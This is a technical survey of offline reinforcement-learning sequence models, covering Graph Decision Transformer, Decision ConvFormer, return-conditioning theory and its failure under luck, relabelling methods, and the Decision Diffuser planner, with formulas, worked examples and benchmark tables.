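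Ordinary attention gets its queries and keys by multiplying the token vectors $x$ by two learned matrices, $W_q$ and $W_k$. The score that token $i$ gives token $j$ is the inner product of the two results:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \langle W_q x_i,\; W_k x_j \rangle$$

Before this multiplication, Graph Decision Transformer adds to each token vector a learned vector for the relation between the two tokens, with one part for each direction:

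$$\text{score}_{ij} = \big\langle W_q (x_i + r_{i \to j}),\; W_k (x_j + r_{j \to i}) \big\rangle$$

Suppose every vector is a single number and both matrices equal 1. The model is processing $s_2$, which has the value 1, while $a_1$ and the old label 3 both have the value 0.5. Ordinary attention gives each a score of 0.5. Now let the relation numbers be 1 where an edge exists and 0 elsewhere. The old label has no edge to $s_2$, so it still scores 0.5, but $a_1$ does have one and scores $(1+1)(0.5+1) = 3$. After the exponential step, $a_1$ gets about twelve times the weight of the label.

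Cai and Lam (2019) developed the formula in *Graph Transformer for Graph-to-Sequence Learning* to turn graphs into text. They multiply out the brackets into four terms. One measures how well the contents of the two tokens match, two combine the relation with the content of one token, and one depends on the relation alone. In the example, these terms are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1. The last term lets the network favour connected pairs whatever the tokens contain.

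A missing edge changes an attention score but does not block attention, so every token can still draw on all earlier ones. Cai and Lam wanted this because older graph networks pass information only between neighbours, so information needs ten layers to cross ten edges. Hu and colleagues kept it for tasks such as Atari, where information from much earlier can matter, and they block only attention to future tokens. The relation vectors do not change the value vectors, so an edge affects only how much a token contributes.

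Decision Transformer predicts the action from the output at the state token alone, so the return-to-go can influence the action only through attention. Graph Decision Transformer also gives the return-to-go a direct path to the action by concatenating the outputs at $\hat R_t$ and $s_t$ and passing them through a fully connected layer. Hu and colleagues did not test this change separately from the graph.

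*Graph Decision Transformer* adds an optional second transformer to capture image detail, and the combined model is called GDT-plus. The design follows *StARformer* by Shang, Kahatapitiya and colleagues (2021), which cuts each image into patches and uses attention to relate them to the action and reward. In GDT-plus the patches are 14 pixels wide, so a screen of 84 by 84 pixels gives 36 of them. The joined feature from the graph transformer comes after the patches in the sequence, so it can draw on every part of the screen before the model predicts the action.

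### Results and ablations

On Atari, Hu and colleagues used the same four games, amount of data and scoring scale as the original paper.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Graph Decision Transformer | StARformer | GDT-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 393.5 | 436.1 | 441.7 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 51.7 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 108.4 | 110.8 | 111.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

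The graph model scores higher than Decision Transformer in all four games, though its Qbert score is less than half of CQL's 104.2. Adding patches raises scores slightly further in three games, but in Breakout and Qbert the gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison with Decision Transformer doesn't isolate the graph's effect, because Hu and colleagues copied Decision Transformer's scores from the original paper and gave their own model higher target returns in two games, 120 instead of 90 in Breakout and 5,000 instead of 2,500 in Qbert.

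On the nine D4RL robot datasets, Graph Decision Transformer averages 77.3, compared with 74.7 for Decision Transformer. (Hu and colleagues print 76.8 for the graph model, which doesn't match their own scores.) Some of this small gain may come from size, because the graph model has six layers with eight attention heads each, while the original had three layers with one head each. Their table also repeats an outdated average of 63.9 for CQL, which averages 77.6 on the newer data, about the same as the graph model.

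GDT-plus averages 79.1 on the robot tasks. These tasks have no images to split up, so the second transformer receives the state vector instead. Most of GDT-plus's lead over the plain graph model comes from one dataset, Hopper medium. Wang and colleagues list the GDT-plus scores under the name GDT in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*.

The ablations are better evidence for the graph because they change one thing at a time. Hu and colleagues compared the causal edges with edges between all pairs, random edges and no edges, on Atari and on the medium robot data. The causal edges did best on both. Full connection and no connection performed about equally, as expected, because a relation that is the same for every pair gives the network no information about which pairs belong together. Random edges sometimes helped where history matters and hurt performance elsewhere, so some of the benefit may depend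 little on whether the edges are correct.

Hu and colleagues also varied the reward information, giving the models the return-to-go, the reward at each step, or neither. Both models did better with some reward information than with none. Decision Transformer did much worse with stepwise rewards than with the return-to-go, while the graph model's performance fell less and still beat Decision Transformer's best version. They conclude that the graph reduces dependence on the return-to-go. The robot part of this test used only medium data, where there is less difference between good and bad trajectories for the return-to-go to mark than in a mixed dataset.

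### Local filters in place of attention

Graph Decision Transformer encourages attention to related tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed attention altogether in *Decision ConvFormer*. They had found that Decision Transformer spread its attention over all 20 timesteps on Hopper's medium data. When they replaced the computed attention weights with one table of weights, learned directly and used for every input, the table concentrated on nearby tokens and the model scored far higher.

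Decision ConvFormer simplifies this further with short filters. For the token at position $p$ and each number $q$ in its vector, the output is

$$C[p,q] = \sum_{l=0}^{5} w_q[l]\; X[p-l,\,q]$$

where $X$ holds the token vectors and $w_q$ is one of three learned filters, depending on whether position $p$ holds a return-to-go, a state or an action. At $s_t$ the filter covers $s_t$, $\hat R_t$, $a_{t-1}$, $s_{t-1}$, $\hat R_{t-1}$ and $a_{t-2}$. Unlike attention weights, the filter weights stay the same whatever the tokens contain. Each layer reaches back five tokens, so the three layers used for the robots reach back fifteen, or five timesteps. The filters need about 8,000 parameters where attention needed 198,000.

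Kim and colleagues report an average of 82.2 for Decision ConvFormer on the nine robot datasets, against 76.4 for a Decision Transformer that they retrained and tuned. For both models, they tried six target returns in the simulator and kept the best score, which an offline user could not do. Much of the lead comes from Hopper medium, where Decision ConvFormer scored 92.5 and Decision Transformer 68.4. That result needed token vectors of 256 numbers. With the usual 128, the scores were 69.7 and 63.1.

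A shorter memory alone does not explain the gain. When Kim and colleagues cut Decision Transformer's context length from 20 to 8, its average score on Hopper's medium and replay data fell from 77.0 to 74.8, and at a length of 2 it fell to 72.5.

Decision ConvFormer averaged 86.2 on eight Atari games, compared with 62.2 for Decision Transformer. A hybrid with attention in its last layer reached 94.7, which suggests that longer memory still helps somewhat in these games. The retrained Decision Transformer scored 28.8 on Qbert, almost twice the original figure, after ten passes through the data instead of five. Hu and colleagues also trained for up to ten passes, so part of their Qbert gain may come from longer training.

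Kim and colleagues tested which inputs the trained models depended on by setting one kind of input to zero at run time on Hopper medium. Decision Transformer lost a little performance whichever kind they removed. Decision ConvFormer lost none when they removed past actions, but more than 40% when they removed either the returns-to-go or the past states. It therefore depends more on the return label than Decision Transformer does, whereas Graph Decision Transformer seems to depend on it less. Both outscore Decision Transformer, so how strongly a model depends on the return label can't by itself explain the improvement.

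### Dropping tokens and moving the return label

Kumawat and Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *AdaCred*, let the network learn which tokens to discard. At each timestep, one transformer processes the previous action, the reward and patches of the screen, and another combines the results over time. In both, a small scoring function gives every token a probability of being useful, and a sampling step turns that into a mask of ones and zeros. Training starts with action prediction alone, then adds a penalty when the share of tokens kept differs from a chosen quota:

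$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \alpha L_{\text{eff}}$$

In practice, the mask keeps a token if it helps the network reproduce the recorded action. Kumawat and Mukhopadhyay describe the mask as keeping whatever contributes to future reward, but neither part of this loss contains a reward.

In Breakout, the mask discarded the unchanging middle of the screen and kept the ball and paddle. Pruning half of the image tokens and none of the temporal ones raised the score to about 2.8 times that of the unpruned model, but pruning half of the temporal tokens and none of the image ones lowered the score.

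AdaCred's main version keeps 75% of both kinds, according to its results table, although the text describes this as 75% pruning. It scored 77 raw points in Breakout, against 52 without pruning and 76.9 for Decision Transformer. The unpruned model follows StARformer's design, for which Hu and colleagues list 124.1 points, so AdaCred improved on a weak baseline.

A simpler change removes the return-to-go tokens, since the older ones are redundant in theory. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang and colleagues feed the transformer only states and actions, then use the latest return-to-go to rescale and shift the output just before the action prediction. This raises the average over the nine robot datasets from 75.0 to 82.6. Just hiding the older return-to-go tokens from attention gives 75.3, so most of the gain comes from the new way of using the return-to-go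 to predict the action. In *Unified token representations for sequential decision models*, Tian and Chen (2025) merge the return-to-go, the state and the previous action into one token, which cuts the number of token pairs to a ninth. *Decision MetaMamba* (2026) notes that replacing the transformer with Mamba, another kind of sequence model, brought only limited gains.

### The same loss and the same data

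Hu and colleagues describe their model as a "drop-in replacement" for Decision Transformer, because training and use stay the same. Kim and colleagues minimise the same squared error between predicted and recorded actions, Wang and colleagues also leave the loss unchanged, and AdaCred adds only its quota. All these models learn from the same kind of recorded episodes, mostly from the same D4RL and Atari files.

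If someone changes a recorded Hopper torque from 0.5 to −0.9, all of these models are trained to predict −0.9 at that step. Graph Decision Transformer places the same edges around the false torque as around the true one, because the edges depend on a token's type and position, not its content. Decision ConvFormer applies the same filters to both values. AdaCred's mask favours tokens that help predict the recorded actions, including the false one. None of these models checks whether the recorded action could have led to the recorded next state.

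In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in Decision Transformer, Graph Decision Transformer and Decision ConvFormer, though they altered the trained weights and not the original dataset. Protecting against bad data requires changing more than the network's architecture. For example, *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) changes Decision Transformer's network, but also modifies its loss and corrects suspect data during training.

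## What asking for a high return can and cannot achieve

Decision Transformer and its variants all learn how likely each action was in the recorded data, given the situation and the return that followed. This is different from learning which action causes a high return, and the difference matters when luck affects the return.

### A lucky gamble

In a hypothetical one-move game, the safe action always returns 5. The risky action returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 1. The dataset contains 1,000 plays by a behaviour policy that chose each action half the time, which gives 500 returns of 5, about 50 of 10 and about 450 of 0. Every play that returned 10 used the risky action. A model asked for 10 will therefore choose the risky action every time and get an average return of 1, although the safe action would have returned 5.

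More data would not help, because the model has made no error in its estimate. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write down the policy that such a model approaches with unlimited data:

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(R \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(R \mid s)}$$

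Here $\beta$ is the behaviour policy and $R$ is the requested return. The fraction raises the probability of actions that were followed by the return $R$ more often than average. For the risky action and a target of 10, the formula gives a probability of $0.5 \times 0.1 / 0.05 = 1$. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same identity for tasks with several kinds of reward.

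A target return of 5 would select the safe action, but the user would have to know that 5 is the best return that an action can reliably produce. Users commonly request the highest return in the data, or more, which selects the gamble. Cloning the best episodes also selects the gamble, since the top 5% of these plays are all lucky wins. Temporal-difference learning averages over the outcomes of each action, so it values the gamble at 1 and the safe action at 5, and chooses the safe action.

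Sometimes no target return makes the model reliably choose the best action. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added here, a good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad one does so with probability 0.1, but the behaviour policy took the good action only 10% of the time. In 1,000 plays, the good action gives a return of 1 about 90 times out of 100, and the bad one about 90 times out of 900. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, when always picking the good action would average 0.9. The only other target that occurs in the data is 0, which leads to the bad action about 99% of the time.

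### When return conditioning finds a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works under three conditions. They assume unlimited data, a network that can represent any policy, and episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1.

- Coverage: from every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of recorded episodes achieve exactly the requested return.
- Near-determinism: for every state and action, the reward and next state differ from one fixed outcome with probability at most $\epsilon$.
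- Consistency: the target falls by each reward received, as Decision Transformer's update rule ensures.

The average return then falls short of the requested one by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Suppose an episode has 10 steps, the highest possible return is 10, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. If a tenth of the episodes achieve the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only one in a hundred does, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. Rare returns are risky targets because a little randomness can account for most of the episodes that achieve them.

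In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is 0, and a model asked for the best achievable return will achieve it if the coverage condition holds, which requires the data to already include episodes with that return. The theorem does not guarantee that the model can do better than the best episodes in the data.

With limited data, coverage can be a severe problem even without randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which only returns above $H/2$ favour the right first move. To earn that much, the behaviour policy must take an action about $H/2$ times when it has only a one-in-ten chance of choosing it each time. With 20-step episodes, the dataset would need on the order of ten billion episodes. Temporal-difference learning instead needs examples of the individual transitions, which are common.

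They also tested coverage in a simulator where a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the middle. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. With a reward that increased smoothly towards the goal, return-conditioned models did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a temporal-difference method. Then they changed only the rewards, giving 1 for each step in the goal and −1 for each step in a ring around it. Almost every walk that reached the goal spent more steps in the ring than in the goal, so the data contained almost no high returns, and the return-conditioned models never achieved a positive return.

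The problem of luck is hard to see in the standard benchmarks, because the D4RL robots are deterministic and the Atari games nearly so. Bhargava and colleagues added random noise to the actions of trained models on D4RL. With moderate noise and medium-expert data, Decision Transformer, CQL and behaviour cloning all declined by similar amounts, but with stronger noise and replay data, CQL declined less than the others. The noise was added only during evaluation, so the training data contained no extra lucky episodes. The experiment therefore measures how well a policy handles disturbances and provides little evidence about the gamble.

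### Removing luck from the label

One remedy is to label each episode with the average return of all episodes that show the same behaviour, instead of its own return. In the gamble, every risky play would be labelled 1, including the ones that paid 10, and every safe play would be labelled 5, so the better action would have the highest label.

The difficulty is to group episodes by behaviour without also grouping them by luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, propose a method called ESPER, which trains a network to assign each episode $\tau$ to a cluster $I(\tau)$. The network minimises

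$$-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I(\tau)) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t, I(\tau))$$

The first term rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions. The second penalises clusters that help predict the next state beyond what the history and the action already reveal. A second network learns to predict the next state, and the clustering network has to remove any extra information that would improve that prediction. A cluster for "took the risk" is not penalised, but a cluster for "took the risk and won" is penalised if the win is visible in the next state. ESPER then computes the average return of each cluster and trains a Decision Transformer with those averages as labels.

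Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three games of chance. In the first, a simple gamble, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The second is Connect Four against an opponent who neglects the rightmost column in a fifth of the games, and some of the data comes from a player who always uses that column. The third is a short version of the puzzle 2048. The highest possible average return in each game is 1.

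| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is doubtful, because the paper's text says the model never averaged more than 0.2. In 2048, the return-conditioned model did not improve when its data increased from 5% of the 5 million steps to all of them, which is consistent with the theory's prediction. ESPER also achieved returns closer to those requested, which matters to a user who cannot test targets in the environment.

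ESPER depends on a good model of how states change, and its two opposed networks can be hard to train. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Dichotomy of Control*. First, the penalty concerns only the next state, so it does not cover luck that appears only in the reward. Second, when two very different behaviours have the same average return, the model receives the same label for both and may blend them.

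Their own method drops the return as a label. A network summarises the future of each episode in a vector $z$, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history, the state and $z$. The summary must satisfy two constraints at every step:

$$\text{MI}(r_t; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \text{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

MI is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity gives about another. $z$ must give no further information about the reward or the next state once the history and the action are known. It can still describe the agent's future choices, so in the gamble it can encode "risky" or "safe" but not "won".

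At run time the program samples many values of $z$, estimates the average return for each, and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate, so the user doesn't have to choose a target. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate for each $z$ equals the policy's actual average return if the constraints hold exactly, training is perfect, and the rewards and transitions in the data match the real environment. Falsified data would violate the last condition. In practice, Yang and colleagues replace the exact constraints with a penalty.

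On a two-action game like the one with win rates of 0.9 and 0.1, Yang and colleagues' method found the better action at every setting they tried, while return conditioning and cloning the winning plays showed no preference between the two actions. They also tested on FrozenLake, a grid of ice where the agent often slides sideways. When 30% of the recorded actions were random, Decision Transformer did about as well as their method. At 70%, it was hardly better than plain cloning, while their method still learned a reasonable policy. They acknowledge that their method does not solve stitching.

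### Combining parts of different episodes

Stitching can fail without any luck. Suppose two recorded episodes cross at a junction M:

| Episode | First move | Second move | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to M, reward 5 | M to a dead end, reward 0 | 5 |
| 2 | B to M, reward 0 | M to the goal, reward 10 | 10 |

The best route from A goes through M to the goal and earns 15. Temporal-difference learning finds it, because episode 2 gives M a value of 10, which makes the move from A to M worth 15.

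Decision Transformer has never received the label 15 at A. Suppose it moves to M anyway and collects 5, so the target falls to 10. In the data, the label 10 at M is followed by the move to the goal. But the model's input also includes the earlier visit to A, which points to a different move because every recorded episode that came from A went on to the dead end.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built this situation in their simulator. A simple network that received only the current state and the target did almost as well as temporal-difference methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely, which they attribute to its use of the history. When they added a third kind of episode, which left the starting area in another direction, the simple network failed too. It had apparently succeeded before because the most common first move led to the junction, and the high target had contributed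 little.

Q-learning Decision Transformer corrects the labels. Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, first train CQL on the dataset to get an estimated value $\hat V(s)$ for each state. Then they work backwards through each episode and recompute its returns-to-go:

$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\big(R_t,\; \hat V(s_t)\big)$$

In episode 1, the return-to-go at M is 0, but CQL's value for M is 10. The label on the move from A to M therefore rises from 5 to 15, while the label on the move to the dead end stays at 0. The last step is to train an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels. Taking the larger of the two values makes sense because CQL is designed to underestimate, so a CQL value above the recorded return is probably closer to the truth. Even with the new labels, the history at M is unfamiliar to the model, because no episode in the data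 goes from A to the goal.

The table gives their scores on D4RL's point mazes, with a reward only at the goal.

| Maze | CQL | Decision Transformer | Q-learning version | Q-learning version, discounted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

The first version of the relabelling improved results, but they remained well below CQL's. CQL discounts future rewards and the labels did not, so CQL's values were often too low to replace the labels. Discounting the labels as well closed most of the gap, though Yamagata and colleagues needed a different discount factor for the large maze.

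The method also inherits CQL's mistakes. In a test that moved all the reward to the end of the episode, CQL overestimated the values in Walker2d's replay data, and the relabelled model scored 29.6 on that dataset, against 51.6 for the original. Across the six datasets in the test, the relabelled model averaged 43.0 and the original averaged 50.8.

*Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023) changes the history at run time and leaves the labels unchanged. The model estimates the highest return achievable after histories of different lengths and keeps the length with the highest estimate. At M, the history "A, then M" has led only to 0, whereas "M" alone has led to 10, so the program drops A from the input and the model can continue as if it had come from B. This method suits deterministic tasks. When luck matters, searching for the highest return is likely to repeat the mistake of the gamble, because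 a lucky win would make a short history look better than it is.

### Exceeding the best return in the data

In Seaquest, the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues could score higher than the best episode in its data. Yamagata and colleagues tested this ability on Hopper's replay data by removing a growing share of the episodes, starting with the best, and training on the rest. CQL generally beat the best remaining episode once any had been removed, but Decision Transformer never did. The Q-learning version of Decision Transformer scored higher than the original, and with 40% or 50% of the episodes removed, it beat the best remaining episode and came close to CQL.

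This result comes from one dataset, but it fits the theory. The data provide no coverage of returns above the highest recorded one, so the model's response to such a target depends on how the network extrapolates. Seaquest and the graph experiment show that extrapolation can work, but a user cannot know in advance whether it will.

### Where Decision Transformer stands now

Bhargava and colleagues provide the best evidence for Decision Transformer, which comes from tests with sparse rewards and poor data. Besides the delayed-reward test on D4RL, they compared the methods on the robot-arm data from partly trained agents, with a reward only for success. Decision Transformer succeeded in 88% of attempts, plain cloning in 57% and CQL in 30%. Giving CQL a reward at every step raised its success rate only to 35%. They also doubled the size of several datasets by adding random behaviour. Decision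 Transformer and CQL both lost less than 10% of their scores on average, but CQL's results varied widely between datasets. Its score fell almost to zero on one set of human demonstrations and nearly doubled on another.

Other methods did better under some conditions. CQL performed best on D4RL with the original rewards. Plain behaviour cloning performed best on human demonstrations. With skilled operators, it succeeded 91% of the time, against 83% for Decision Transformer, and it was also best with poor operators.

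Omori and colleagues accept most of these measurements but object to the choice of comparison methods. On the robot-arm tasks, cloning trained only on the successful episodes succeeded in 89% of attempts and Decision Transformer in 86%, with a network about half the size. When they trained Decision Transformer on the successful episodes alone, it reached 91%. These differences are all within the variation between training runs.

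They argue that this is to be expected, since a label for success or failure adds nothing to what the filter already uses. Their conclusion covers robot tasks whose state is a short list of numbers, but not cases like Atari, where filtering left too little data, or uses that need one model to perform at several levels. For an ordinary robot dataset with enough successful episodes, filtered cloning is the sensible first choice.

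Recent benchmark tables mostly compare descendants of Decision Transformer with each other. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for several on D4RL. The Q-value Regularized Transformer (QT) and the Value-Guided Decision Transformer (VDT) add learned values to the sequence model. The Long-Short Decision Transformer (LSDT) instead combines long-range and local processing of the history. The paper's own model, DT-JEPA, predicts a summary of the future to replace the return, then uses learned values during fine-tuning. TD3-BC is a temporal-difference method with an added imitation term. The averages below are calculated from the paper's individual scores.

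| Method | Nine robot datasets | Three point mazes | Two medium ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-BC | 77.7 | 53.4 | 6.6 |
| QT | 86.7 | 90.8 | 38.0 |
| VDT | 82.2 | 77.1 | 39.9 |
| LSDT | 83.8 | 13.1 | 76.9 |
| DT-JEPA | 87.8 | 93.7 | 63.4 |

The point-maze results fit the account of stitching, since the sequence models with learned values do far better there than LSDT. The ant-maze results contradict it, since LSDT scores highest in these mazes, where a four-legged robot has to find its way. On the robot datasets the gaps are small, and Wang and colleagues' decoupled Decision Transformer reached 82.6 without learning any values. DT-JEPA's design also includes a phase of new interaction with the environment, so the comparison is not purely offline.

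The original Decision Transformer was included only in a separate test, on tasks whose reward functions were absent from training. It averaged 66.6, compared with 87.3 for DT-JEPA. DT-JEPA still scored 80.4 without guidance from learned values, so most of its advantage came from other parts of the design, such as the predicted future. This test puts the original model at a disadvantage because it learned from returns based on different reward functions.

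## Decision Diffuser: planning by removing noise

Decision Transformer outputs one action at a time without planning where it should lead. Decision Diffuser, which Ajay and colleagues published a year later, plans by generating a whole sequence of future states at once, then works out which action would lead to the next one. Like Decision Transformer, it learns from recorded trajectories with their returns, and the user requests a high return at run time. The generator is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

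### Adding noise and predicting it

A diffusion model is a network trained to predict the random noise added to a real example. For a planner, the example is a piece of a recorded trajectory, written as a grid with one column per timestep and one row per number in the state. Hopper's state has eleven numbers, so a hundred timesteps make a grid of 1,100 numbers.

Call the clean grid $x_0$. The program adds noise in $K$ steps, each of which shrinks the grid slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

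$$x_k = \sqrt{\alpha_k}\,x_{k-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

The designer chooses the numbers $\alpha_k$ in advance so that almost nothing of the original remains after the last step. The steps combine into a single formula, so training can jump straight to any noise level. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-Diffuser*, write it as

$$x_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

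where $\bar\alpha_k$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $k$.

Suppose one number in the grid is 2, $\bar\alpha_k$ is 0.64 and the random draw is −0.5. The noisy value is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times (-0.5) = 1.3$. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy grid and the step number, and its target is the noise, −0.5. The loss is the squared error, averaged over training examples, noise levels and random draws:

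$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{k,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, k) \rVert^2\right]$$

If the network predicts −0.4, the squared error is 0.01. The same prediction gives an estimate of the clean value, $(1.3 + 0.6 \times 0.4)/0.8 = 1.925$, so a network that predicts noise well has also learned what real trajectories look like.

To generate a new trajectory, the program fills the grid with pure noise and works backwards from step $K$. At each step it removes part of the predicted noise and adds a smaller dose of fresh noise. An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, give the standard update:

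$$x_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(x_k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\right) + \sigma_k z$$

Here $z$ is the fresh noise and $\sigma_k$ sets its size.

Removing all the noise in one step would not work, because the best single guess from pure noise is the average of all the training examples, which may resemble none of them. With many small steps, randomness moves the sample towards one kind of trajectory early on, and the later steps fill in the details. Decision Transformer's squared-error loss gives it no way to pick one of several good options, so when torques of −1 and +1 were equally good, its best prediction was 0. A well-trained diffusion model would produce a value near −1 on some runs and near +1 on others.

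### Diffuser and its return predictor

Janner and colleagues applied this method to offline reinforcement learning in 2022 with a planner called Diffuser. Its grid contains actions as well as states. The diffusion model is not trained on rewards, so on its own it generates trajectories like those in the dataset, both good and bad.

The help comes from a separate network, which learns to predict the return of a noisy trajectory. At run time the program follows that network's gradient, the direction in which the predicted return rises fastest. This is called classifier guidance. Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, write the adjusted noise prediction as

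$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k,k) - w\,\sigma_k \nabla_{x_k} \log p(y \mid x_k)$$

where $y$ is the desired property, here a high return, $w$ is the strength of the guidance and $\sigma_k$ is now the noise level at step $k$. The program subtracts predicted noise from the grid, so lowering the prediction along the gradient moves the trajectory up the gradient. If more speed in column 12 would raise the predicted return, each step adds a little speed there.

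Ajay and colleagues object that using learned values to guide the plan can steer it towards unfamiliar actions whose value is overestimated, a problem also found in temporal-difference learning.

### What Decision Diffuser changes

Decision Diffuser has no separate return predictor. During training, the diffusion network receives each trajectory's return, scaled to between 0 and 1, as an extra input. At run time, the user sets this input to 1.

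Decision Diffuser's grid also contains only states. Ajay and colleagues leave out the actions for two reasons. Some tasks have discrete actions, which suit Gaussian noise poorly, and joint torques are hard to predict because they change less smoothly than states from one timestep to the next.

A plan made of states doesn't move a robot, so a second network, the inverse dynamics model $f_\phi$, infers the action that leads from one state to the next. The training loss has one term for each network:

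$$L(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_k,\,(1-\beta)\,y + \beta\varnothing,\,k) \rVert^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert a - f_\phi(s,s') \rVert^2\right]$$

In the first term, $y$ is the scaled return and $\varnothing$ is a blank label. The switch $\beta$ is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so the network learns to predict the noise both with the return (the conditional prediction) and without it (the unconditional prediction).

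The second term is ordinary supervised learning on single transitions, without rewards or returns. Because the two networks share no parameters, the return label can affect an action only through the planned states.

The diffusion network is a temporal U-Net, a convolutional network that treats the grid like an image. The inverse dynamics model is a small two-layer network.

### From a request to an action

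At every timestep, the program goes through the following steps.

1. It observes the current state and adds it to a history of up to 20 states.
2. It fills a grid of 100 columns with random noise.
3. It overwrites the first columns with the history, so that the plan has to continue from what really happened.
4. The network predicts the noise twice, once for a return of 1 and once for the blank label, and the program combines the two predictions.
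5. The program removes part of the combined noise and adds fresh noise with half the usual variance. It then goes back to step 3, until it has done this 100 times.
6. The inverse dynamics model receives the current state and the next planned state and outputs an action. The robot executes it, and the program discards the rest of the plan and starts again.

The combination in step 4 is classifier-free guidance:

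$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

Suppose the unconditional prediction for one number is 0.2, the conditional prediction is 0.5 and the guidance scale $\omega$ is 1.5. The guided prediction is then $0.2 + 1.5 \times (0.5 - 0.2) = 0.65$, which lies beyond the conditional one. A scale of 1, which is plain conditioning, would give 0.5. Ajay and colleagues used scales from 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the task, because they found that plain conditioning reproduced too much of the mediocre behaviour in the data.

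By Bayes' rule, guidance is intended to generate trajectories in proportion to $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^\omega$, where $\omega$ is the guidance scale. If two kinds of plan are equally common in the data but one is four times as likely to have the requested return, plain conditioning ($\omega = 1$) generates the more likely kind four times as often as the other. A scale of 1.5 generates it eight times as often, since $4^{1.5} = 8$.

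The program does this only approximately. An and Zhou show that combining predictions at each noise level generally gives a different result from adding noise to the combined distribution. In their example with three bell curves, the combined prediction corresponds to a variance of 1.94 instead of the correct 1.75.

Reducing the noise in step 5 is called low-temperature sampling, and it favours typical trajectories over unusual ones. On Hopper's medium-expert data, Decision Diffuser scored 111.8 with half the usual variance, 107.1 with the full variance and 104.3 with no fresh noise.

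Unlike Decision Transformer, which subtracts each reward from its target, this procedure never uses the reward, so it can run where no reward signal is available. The drawback is that the request stays at 1 for the whole episode. Lu and colleagues point out that the return that is still achievable may change as a task progresses, and that no simple rule exists for adjusting the request.

### Results on D4RL

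The table gives averages over the three robots, calculated from the scores that Ajay and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 70.3 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 58.3 |
| medium-replay | 71.4 | 66.7 | 62.0 | 72.6 |
| medium-expert | 103.7 | 98.5 | 100.8 | 101.9 |
| all nine | 81.8 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 77.6 |

Here the CQL scores come from the newer datasets, so the comparison is fairer than the one in the Decision Transformer paper. Decision Diffuser leads by about four points, but more than half of that lead comes from one dataset, Hopper medium, where it scored 79.3 and CQL scored 58.5. It is slightly behind on the replay data.

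Decision Diffuser averaged 61 and CQL 51.2 on two datasets in which a robot arm performs a series of kitchen tasks. This lead is more impressive because the arm has to complete several stages in a row.

The lead over Diffuser is harder to judge because Diffuser's reported score on Hopper medium varies widely between sources. Ajay and colleagues list 58.5, and Lu and colleagues list 74.3. Lo's bachelor's thesis, *What's the Point of Diffusion Planning in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), quotes an earlier result of 89.5 and reports 70.8 from two new training runs.

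### Leaving out the actions

Ajay and colleagues compared four models on Hopper to separate the effect of the return label from that of the state-only plan. One was the original Diffuser, and the other three used the return as a label but differed in what they generated.

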